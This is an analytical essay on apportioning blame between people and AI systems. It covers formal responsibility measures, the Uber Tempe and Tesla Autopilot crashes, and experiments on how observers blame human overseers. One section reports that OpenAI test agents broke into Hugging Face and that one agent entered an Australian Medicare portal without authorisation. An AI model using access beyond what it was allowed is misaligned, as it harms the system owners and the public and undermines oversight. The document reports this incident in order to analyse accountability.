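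In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern offer a way round this. They count the smallest number of other things, *k*, that would have to change before the outcome depended on a particular action. The action's *degree of responsibility* is then

1/(k + 1),

or zero if the action was not a cause at all.

If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six votes for him was decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those six voters scores 1. If he wins 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote decided the result, so *k* is 5 and each voter scores 1/6.

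In the insurer's case, the harm occurs if the agent errs and either the reviewer or the timer approves. Without the agent's error, there would have been no wrongful refusal, so the error scores 1. The reviewer's approval makes a difference only after one change, removing the timer's approval, so it scores 1/2. The timer's approval scores 1/2 for the same reason.

These scores add up to 2, and those in the 6–5 election add up to 6. Because the scores don't have to add up to 1, the insurer can't use them directly to split a bill. They also measure causation, not blame. The agent's error has the highest score here, but few people would conclude that the agent deserves the most blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out people's intentions and alternatives, although they think moral judgements need both.

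An organisation could exploit the formula by adding redundant approvals. If the insurer added a second AI system whose approval was also enough on its own, the reviewer's score would fall to 1/3, even though she would be no more careful and the family would be no better off. If the insurer instead required approval from both the reviewer and the timer, withholding either approval would stop the refusal, so each would score 1.

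The result also depends on which possibilities the analyst considers. Suppose the refusal goes out as soon as the first approval arrives, so that the reviewer's approval at 6.02 sends it and the timer never acts. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's rock hits it first. Suzy scores 1 if the analyst may consider a case in which Billy throws and misses, but 1/2 if the analyst rules that case out because Billy never misses. The reviewer's score likewise depends on whether the inquiry may consider a case in which the timer fails. The timer scores zero either way, because it did not cause this refusal.

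*Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) reviews a refined definition of causation that accounts for what is normal, which is known to affect what people call a cause. This may help with a timer that has never failed, but someone still has to decide what counts as normal. The inquiry must also decide whose actions to include. If it takes the timer as a given, the director who installed it gets no score. If it includes her decision to install it, she scores 1/2 in the case with both approvals.

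Chockler and Halpern define a separate *degree of blame*, which depends on what a person believed before acting. It is the average of her degrees of responsibility across the situations she thought possible, weighted by how likely she thought each one was. In their example, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, and only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but if each marksman thought all ten rifles were equally likely to hold the live bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

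If the reviewer believed that 1% of the drafts were wrong, her degree of blame for the family's refusal is 0.01 × 1/2, or 0.005. But a lawyer might argue that she should have looked for the premium receipt, which would have shown her that the draft was almost certainly wrong. With that knowledge, her degree of blame would be about 1/2, a hundred times as high. The formula doesn't determine which figure applies, because that depends on whether she should have stopped to ask for a file that her screen did not show.

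The degree of blame depends just as much on which outcome is being judged. The director had no reason to expect that this particular family would suffer, so her degree of blame for the refusal they received is tiny too. But she could be almost sure that, within a year, the timer would send out at least one wrongful refusal that no person had approved. Her degree of blame for that outcome is close to 1, because it could not happen without the timer. An inquiry limited to one family's case will understate the part played by whoever chose the policy.

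### Measuring how much the reviewer decides

Instead of examining one refusal, an inquiry could look at thousands of decisions and ask how much the reviewer's choices added to the agent's. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, measure this with *entropy*, the amount of uncertainty about a result. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain result has an entropy of 0. If Z is the final decision, the person's share of causal responsibility is

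H(Z given everything the automation found and recommended) / H(Z),

where H stands for entropy. In other words, it is the proportion of the uncertainty about the final decision that remains once the automation's output is known. If the agent's output always determines the decision, the share is 0. If the decision is independent of the agent's output, the share is 1.

Suppose the agent recommends payment and refusal equally often, and the reviewer follows it except in 3% of cases, picked at random. Without knowing the recommendation, an observer is as unsure of the final decision as of a coin toss, so H(Z) is 1 bit. Once the observer knows the recommendation, the remaining uncertainty is

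−0.03 log₂ 0.03 − 0.97 log₂ 0.97 ≈ 0.19 bits.

The reviewer's share is therefore about 0.19, even though she makes the final decision on every claim. If she did not follow 10% of the recommendations, her share would be 0.47.

Her share also depends on the mix of claims. If the agent recommends refusal only 8% of the time and she still departs from 3% of its recommendations, her share rises to 0.40, because the final decision was easier to predict from the start. The insurer should therefore not compare the shares of two departments with very different refusal rates.

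Douer and Meyer applied their measure to a model of a weapon system that classifies targets while a person decides whether to fire. They assumed the person made the best possible use of the system's advice and her own information. Her share of the responsibility fell below 20% once the system was more than twice as good as she was at telling targets from other objects, and it was close to zero once the system was more than three times as good. They conclude that simply demanding a human in the loop can be misleading. They also warn that blaming someone for outcomes she barely influenced may expose her to unjustified liability, the danger that the term "moral crumple zone" describes.

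The measure ignores time, which is a serious gap for an inquiry into fast decisions. It assigns the same share of responsibility to a reviewer with 18 seconds as to one with an hour if their decisions follow the same pattern. Douer and Meyer say that later versions should account for decision time and limited human capacity. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), a follow-up study, calls its analysis an initial step and a proof of concept.

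The measure also doesn't distinguish good influence from bad. Suppose the agent is wrong on 3% of claims, equally often in each direction. One reviewer corrects exactly those claims, raising accuracy from 97% to 100%. Another overrides a random 3% of the recommendations, lowering accuracy to about 94%. Both reviewers have a share of 0.19. A reviewer who ignored the agent and tossed a coin would have a share of 1.

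### A reviewer who rightly agrees every time

Suppose a reviewer reads every file carefully for a month, finds that the agent is right each time, and approves all its decisions. Douer and Meyer's formula puts her share of the responsibility at 0. It would be odd to conclude that she isn't responsible for any of the decisions she approved.

The zero does describe something real, since the policyholders would have received the same letters if the insurer had sent her home for the month and let the agent decide. An insurer that finds a share near zero year after year has reason to ask whether it needs her there.

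But she knew what she was approving and could have stopped it, so she meets the usual conditions for moral responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's measure also gives her a high score of 1 if no decision takes effect without her approval, because each one then depended on her. The two results are compatible because Chockler and Halpern's measure depends on what would have happened if she had acted differently, while Douer and Meyer's depends on how much her choices varied once the agent's were known.

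A reviewer who approves everything unread also gets a share of 0, so an inquiry can't distinguish her from the careful reviewer by their approvals alone. It can do so by using planted errors. Suppose the insurer gives each reviewer a test in which the agent recommends payment and refusal equally often, and half of each kind of recommendation is wrong. The careful reviewer follows the evidence, so the agent's recommendation no longer predicts her decision, and her share is 1. The other reviewer's share is still 0. A share of 0 from a good month is therefore a reason to test a reviewer, but not enough to clear or blame her.

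### The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the system and take over in an emergency.

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data, a camera facing the operator and her phone records. The operator was streaming a television show and looked down about 6 seconds before the crash. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It determined that a collision was imminent with 1.2 seconds left. Uber had designed it not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a crash, and to rely on the operator instead. The operator looked up about a second before impact and began to steer with 0.02 seconds left.

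Nobody could be expected to take over safely with 1.2 seconds' notice, but the operator's job was to watch the road throughout. The NTSB concluded that if she had been attentive, she would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It named her failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause.

The agency also found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and a lack of measures against automation complacency. Uber had switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. It had cameras that could show whether operators were paying attention but rarely checked the recordings. It had also removed the second operator from its test cars, less than five months before the crash according to Fortune (2019), while General Motors' Cruise still used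 two. The NTSB also listed as contributing factors that the pedestrian, who had taken drugs, crossed away from a crosswalk and that Arizona supervised such testing too little.

After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator, began monitoring operators' attention in real time and made the factory-fitted braking available again. Fortune reports that, according to Uber, the company's new software would have recognised the pedestrian and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact.

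Only the operator was held criminally responsible. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber as a company.

I think the safety driver deserved some of the blame, because she could have watched the road and chose to watch a show. But the NTSB described her long distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, and Uber had removed several safeguards that might have prevented the distraction or made it less dangerous. Her conviction addressed her own conduct, but it didn't settle who should have been held responsible for Uber's.

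### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil jury can divide responsibility between a person and a company by percentage. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that he went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour while bending down to look for his dropped phone. The car hit a parked vehicle and the two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

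In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash, leaving the driver with 67% (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). It ordered Tesla to pay $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said the verdict was wrong and that the driver had accepted responsibility from the first day.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby that filed a brief supporting Tesla in July 2026, lists the appeal as pending, so the percentages and the award could still change.

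Punitive damages make up more than four-fifths of the award. In Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), a lawyer for the foundation, which also supports Tesla, argues that the punitive award has no legal basis because the jury held the driver primarily responsible. But a company's share of responsibility is a separate question from how badly it behaved. A company responsible for a third of a harm can still have behaved badly enough to deserve punishment, and a major contributor can have made an innocent mistake. The foundation's other argument, that Tesla did nothing reprehensible, is more relevant. If the appeals court accepts it, the court should overturn the punitive award regardless of how the jury divided responsibility.

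### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and Medicare

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack and published a technical report on it in August.

After the attack, OpenAI reviewed its earlier training and test runs and found that an agent asked to research medical spending had also entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI admitted that its models had accessed Australian government websites without authorisation and that it should have responded better. It said that nobody's personal health records were involved.

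The response caused much of the anger. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates, partly from e-mails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI e-mails a public address at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 29 |
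| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security bodies know | 9 |

An inquiry can divide a delay more easily than a harm, because each side's days sum to the total. Of the 38 days between OpenAI's record of the incident and the news reaching the prime minister's office, OpenAI accounts for at least 29 and the Australian government for nine. Staff at Services Australia first noticed the e-mail about a day and a half after it arrived. But the number of days doesn't measure how much blame each side deserves. OpenAI already knew what had happened, while the agency had to find an unexpected message and check that it was genuine.

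Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, declined to appear. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Kwon called the company's response "not good enough" and said it had learned to inform people even when it had only partial information. He also called the breaches accidental and said OpenAI would support mandatory reporting.

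An accident can still be somebody's fault if reasonable precautions would have prevented it. According to Information Age, this agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. The Australian government's review of the incident recommended considering a new offence for such failures. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, citing the BBC, reports that the offence would cover companies that develop a model that does harm and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A prosecutor would have to show only that the company had not done enough to stop the intrusion, not that anyone there wanted it.

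Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) reports that the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations in November but did not publish the review's findings. The public therefore knows what the reviewers want to change but not how they divided responsibility for what happened. This inquiry, too, separated recommending fixes from assigning blame, but here the public can't check the reasoning behind either.

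### Where the formal measures would have given other answers

| Case | Who was held answerable | Degree of responsibility, 1/(k + 1) | Person's share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | The operator, by conviction; the NTSB also found that Uber contributed | 1 for the operator and 1 for Uber, if either could have prevented the death | Probably low over all test drives, but higher in emergencies |
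| Benavides | The driver 67%, Tesla 33% | 1 for each, if either could have prevented the crash | Unknown without data on how often drivers overrode the system |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI, by its own admission | 1 for OpenAI's missing safeguards and 1 for the flaw in the portal, if either made the difference | 0, if no person took part in the agent's decision |

Chockler and Halpern's measure would have given Uber and the operator the same degree of responsibility, but prosecutors charged only the operator, who was convicted. The measure also can't produce the Florida jury's split of 67% to the driver and 33% to Tesla. If the crash needed both the driver's inattention and a failing on Tesla's part, each scores 1, or 50% when the scores are scaled to add up to 100%. The jury's percentages must reflect something besides this kind of causation, presumably how careless the jury thought each party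 had been.

In the Medicare portal case, the same measure scores Services Australia's security flaw as high as OpenAI's missing safeguards. This is right as a statement about causes, since closing the flaw would have kept the agent out. But it would be a poor guide to blame, just as a court wouldn't make the owner of a weak lock share a burglar's sentence.

Douer and Meyer's measure departs furthest from the outcome in the Medicare case. It assigns people less responsibility the less they take part in a decision, and none when an agent acts entirely alone. Yet OpenAI accepted responsibility because it had built the agent, set it to work and failed to restrain it. The measure covers only the person working alongside the automation and leaves out those who decided how much to automate. An inquiry that relied on it alone would find no one responsible whenever a company had removed its last reviewer.

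In all three cases, the company had set the limits long before the harm. Uber chose to have one operator and no emergency braking, Tesla decided how Autopilot would behave when a driver looked away, and OpenAI decided what its test agents could reach. Uber and OpenAI also had records that could have revealed the problem earlier. Uber rarely looked at its recordings of operators, and OpenAI took almost two months to find the intrusion among what it described as billions of runs. An inquiry should therefore examine what a company could have learned from its logs, as well as what its staff knew.

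The findings against the operator in Tempe and the driver in Florida are weak precedents for blaming the insurer's reviewer. The operator and the driver could each have prevented a death by watching the road, but both were looking at or for a phone. The reviewer was looking at her screen, and 18 seconds with a one-line summary were not enough to find the error. The findings about Uber's supervision are a better guide to what the insurer should examine, although none of these cases settles what should happen to the reviewer.

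## How reviewers and onlookers assign blame

The people who decide what happens to the insurer's reviewer will have their own intuitions about blame, as will jurors, newspaper readers and the reviewer herself. Those intuitions influence verdicts and dismissals. They also affect daily work, because a reviewer has more reason to avoid the kinds of mistake she expects to be blamed for most. In experiments, the blame people assign often doesn't match how much the person could control, so anyone running an inquiry should know which way such judgements tend to be skewed.

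### Sharing a mistake with an AI

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a team that processed bank loans and had made a mistake. The team was either a person and an AI system or two people, and participants did not learn which member had caused the mistake. They divided the responsibility with a slider, on which 100 meant that the person working with the AI was fully responsible. For teams of two people, 100 meant that the participant or the first employee was fully responsible.

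| Mistake | Person judged | Score with an AI partner | Score with a human partner | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating against applicants (302 participants) | Oneself | 47.8 | 40.8 | 0.24 |
| Falsifying clients' finances (602, with the next row) | Another employee | About 65 | 51.4 | 0.71 |
| Putting wrong file numbers on applications | Another employee | 65.0 | 53.8 | 0.60 |
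| Lending more than clients could repay (296) | Oneself | 58.9 | 48.5 | 0.52 |
| Discriminating against applicants (601, with the next row) | Another employee | 64.1 | 55.1 | 0.40 |
| Discriminating against applicants | Oneself | 55.6 | 45.3 | 0.46 |

In every comparison, participants held the person more responsible when the partner was an AI, even for a filing error that only made another team work overtime. Participants judged themselves more leniently than they judged others, but still accepted more responsibility when their own partner was an AI.

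Participants varied widely around these averages. In the first experiment, the standard deviation was 33 points with an AI partner and 24 with a human one, so two members of an inquiry panel could easily disagree about which partner was more to blame. The slider also covered only the two partners, so participants could not use it to blame the bank's managers for how they had set up the team.

Nyilasy and colleagues explain the effect by *perceived autonomy*, or how free someone seems to make their own choices. People see an AI as working within limits set by others, so they attribute the bad judgement to the person. In the experiment with 602 people, differences in perceived autonomy statistically accounted for 5.3 points of the 12.2-point gap. Two other explanations, that an AI partner threatens people's self-worth and that people think an AI has less of a mind, did not account for the effect.

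The evidence for perceived autonomy comes from only one of the four experiments, and participants rated autonomy after they had assigned responsibility. Those who had just blamed the employee may have rated her as freer in order to justify blaming her. A better test would vary how much freedom the AI has and measure whether blame changes as a result.

### Overseers with only one option

In *Don't blame me*, 274 participants did the overseeing themselves. They watched ten videos from a delivery drone that ran into trouble each time, and had seven seconds per video to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some participants, a support system greyed out the actions it classified as unsafe, leaving four, two or only one. The correct action was always available in the first nine rounds. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, and participants then rated how responsible they felt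 for it.

People with a single option chose faster and more accurately than those with more, but felt less responsible for the crash. They also felt they had done less to cause it and known less about it. They did not compensate by holding the system's developer more responsible. Whether people had two, four or six options made no detectable difference to how responsible they felt or how accurately they chose.

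The researchers warn that a system with two options may still give its overseer only a *pseudo-choice*, which looks like a decision but gives her no real influence. If one option is sensible and the other absurd, she contributes nothing by picking the sensible one, and it would be unreasonable to hold her responsible for the result. The researchers argue that such a design should not satisfy the EU AI Act. Participants in their own study had something close to a pseudo-choice in the button that rejected every action. Pressing it could not save the drone, and participants did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

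The last round supports the warning more strongly than the researchers say. No action could have prevented that crash, yet participants with six options felt more responsible for it than participants with one. Presumably they did not know that all six would fail. So if the insurer's reviewer says that Friday's refusal was her fault, the inquiry should treat this as evidence of how she feels, not of what she could have done.

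### When the person and the machine both fail

In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) gave participants stories in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes, and either could be a person or a machine. Participants rated each driver separately for blame and causal responsibility, from 0 to 100.

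When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver, whether human or machine. In the first experiment, with 786 people, a machine backup that wrongly took over and hit the pedestrian scored 84, and a human backup that did the same scored 87.

The results changed when the main driver failed to swerve and the backup failed to step in. A machine main driver received a blame score of 57 with a human backup and 68 with a machine backup. A machine backup scored 53 behind a human driver and 69 behind a machine. Human drivers scored between 73 and 78 whoever their partner was. Sharing the mistake with a person therefore reduced the blame on the machine but barely changed the blame on the person. The slider that Nyilasy and colleagues used can't separate changes in blame on the machine from changes in blame on the person, so part of their result may also reflect people excusing the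 AI.

Participants had rated the human and machine drivers as about equally competent, so doubts about the machine's skill don't explain the difference. It disappeared in another experiment, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five.

Friday's refusal resembles the case where both drivers fail, because the agent drafted a wrong decision and the reviewer did not stop it. An inquiry that follows the same intuition would be lenient with the agent, and perhaps with the developer who knew about the fault. Awad and colleagues feared that juries would be too lenient with car makers for this reason, and suggested national safety rules instead of relying on lawsuits. A Florida jury assigned two-thirds of the responsibility to the Tesla driver, which fits the pattern, but a single verdict is weak evidence.

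In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) tested with 250 people whether understanding that a driver could hardly have avoided a crash leads people to blame him less. In their stories, a car had driven itself for a long time when it suddenly signalled the driver to take over, and he failed. He was attentive in one version and distracted in the others, either because he had chosen to do something else, such as look for a podcast, or because his mind had wandered.

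Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed them somewhat more than attentive drivers. They blamed drivers whose minds had wandered about as much as those who had deliberately done something distracting. They did not shift blame to the car or its manufacturer.

Blaming the driver who looked for a podcast is defensible, because his choice made him less able to respond. Blaming the driver whose mind wandered is harder to defend, since few people can watch a reliable machine for long without losing focus. The reviewer has a better excuse than either driver, because her employer set the 18 seconds. Beckers and colleagues did not test a case like hers.

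### Disagreeing with an AI that was right

A reviewer can also cause harm by overruling an AI that was right. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case description didn't mention an AI, compared with half when an AI had also missed the bleeding and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

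The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Judging her more harshly when the AI had found the bleeding makes some sense, because its alert gave her a reason to look again. But that reason would be weak if the AI also flagged many healthy scans, so a juror needs to know how often its alerts are wrong.

These figures could make reviewers too reluctant to overrule an AI. Suppose they applied to a reviewer in any field, and every mistake led to a lawsuit. She would lose about 50% of the lawsuits over following a wrong AI and about 75% of those over overruling a correct one. If *q* is the probability that the AI is wrong, her risk of losing a lawsuit is 0.5q if she follows it and 0.75(1 − q) if she overrules it. Overruling is safer for her only if *q* is above 0.6, whereas a reviewer who cared only about accuracy would overrule the AI whenever *q* was above 0.5. The exact threshold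 is specific to this example, but any extra penalty for disagreeing with the AI raises it.

In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, a co-author of the research, argues that radiologists have a strong incentive not to disagree with AI, and that patients undergo needless follow-up scans and tests as a result.

Doctors who judge other doctors share part of this tendency. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) compared the judgments of 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. Participants read about a cancer patient who came to harm after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice on her chemotherapy dose, then rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. The study included physicians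 because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed experts to judge this question, whereas American courts commonly leave it to a jury.

When the AI had recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it less reasonable to reject the advice than to accept it. The Americans rated rejecting it 4.7 and accepting it 5.5, and the German physicians rated them 5.3 and 6.0. When the AI had recommended an unusual dose, each group rated accepting and rejecting it about equally. Every group gave its lowest rating to the doctor who rejected standard advice, departing from both the AI and normal practice. The American results replicate those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021).

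The physicians were about 0.7 points more lenient overall than the Americans. They may understand better how hard such decisions are, or they may be protecting their profession.

### Why the findings seem to conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in who made the mistake and what the person could do about it.

| Situation | How people assigned blame |
|---|---|
| The AI was right and the person overruled it | More to the person than if there had been no AI |
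| The person was right and the machine overruled her | Mostly to the machine |
| Both were wrong | To both, but less to the machine than if another machine had shared the mistake |
| The story doesn't say who was wrong | More to the person than if her partner had been human |
| The overseer had only one option | Less to herself than if she had had several |
| The car had no human driver | Mostly to the car or its maker |

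In the first car experiment, acting last made no significant difference to blame when both drivers had failed. The backup that wrongly took over got most of the blame because only it had made a mistake, not because it acted last.

Blame also depends on who is judging. When the loan team included an AI, observers gave the employee a score of 64 for the discrimination, while participants who imagined being that employee gave themselves 56. An inquiry that hears only from managers may therefore blame the reviewer more than she would blame herself.

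People working with an AI accepted more responsibility in the loan experiment and less in the drone experiment. Perceived autonomy could explain the difference. A loan officer seems freer to choose than her AI partner, while an overseer with only one available action seems to have no freedom at all. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that their effect might reverse if procedures limited the person's choices, but they have not tested this.

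However, people don't seem to check closely whether a person could use her freedom to act. The distracted drivers had a steering wheel but little chance of using it in time, and participants blamed them anyway. In the version of the car experiments with no human driver, the passenger still scored about 30 out of 100. The insurer's reviewer has a visible button for rejecting a draft, and an onlooker may give that button more weight than the 18 seconds she has to decide whether to press it. This last point is a conjecture from separate experiments, since no researcher has varied all these circumstances together.

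All of these participants read short stories online or took part in a simulation and reported what they thought or felt, and nobody lost a job or paid damages. The mock jurors answered a questionnaire individually, whereas a real jury hears opposing experts and deliberates. Awad and colleagues collected their main data in 2017, before most people had used a capable AI system. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, so they were freer to choose among analyses afterwards. The direction of these effects is therefore better established than their size.

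### What an inquiry can do

Researchers have tested two steps that reduce the blame placed on the person. One is telling the people judging a case how often the AI is wrong. In the brain-scan case, when the AI had also missed the bleeding, the share of participants who sided with the patient fell from half to a third once they knew how often the AI's "no bleeding" results were wrong. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, thinks people otherwise assume AI gets everything right. The insurer's inquiry could find out how often the agent's "policy lapsed" finding is wrong and give its panel that figure.

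The other step, having the radiologist read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result, has to be in place before anything goes wrong. In a follow-up experiment with 282 people, the radiologist concluded that there was no bleeding, although the AI had correctly flagged the scan. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that 74.7% of participants sided with the patient if the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result. If she had also read it beforehand, 52.9% did, almost the same share as when the story mentioned no AI.

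Participants may have given her credit for looking first without the AI or simply for looking twice. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* allows for both explanations, and the experiment can't show which is right. It is also unknown whether a first reading would help her if the AI had missed the bleeding too. The experiment gives the insurer another reason to record a reviewer's own judgement before she sees the agent's draft, at least on claims that justify the extra time.

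Neither experiment tested whether blame became more accurate. The radiologist who read the scan twice missed the bleeding both times. An employer could adopt the practice mainly because it looks good in court.

Telling the panel that the person had little chance to prevent the harm may not be enough, because this mattered little to participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues. The insurer could instead have each panel member review a batch of old claims at 18 seconds each, with the same one-line summaries and some planted errors. Nobody has tested whether doing this changes how people assign blame.

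Several cheaper steps follow from the experiments but are also untested:

- The panel can rate the reviewer, the operations director, the insurer and the developer on separate scales, so that blaming one doesn't automatically excuse another.
- It can ask how it would judge the reviewer if a trusted colleague had drafted the refusal. If the answer changes, the panel should be able to give a reason.
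- Someone who doesn't yet know whether the agent was right can judge whether the reviewer's checking was reasonable.
- The panel can include both experienced reviewers and outsiders, since the two may differ in how lenient they are.

Nyilasy and colleagues recommend that organisations write down who can override an AI and when, and train staff to assign responsibility appropriately. They did not test either measure, but a written record of the reviewer's powers would at least let the panel check whether she could open the file before blaming her for not reading it.
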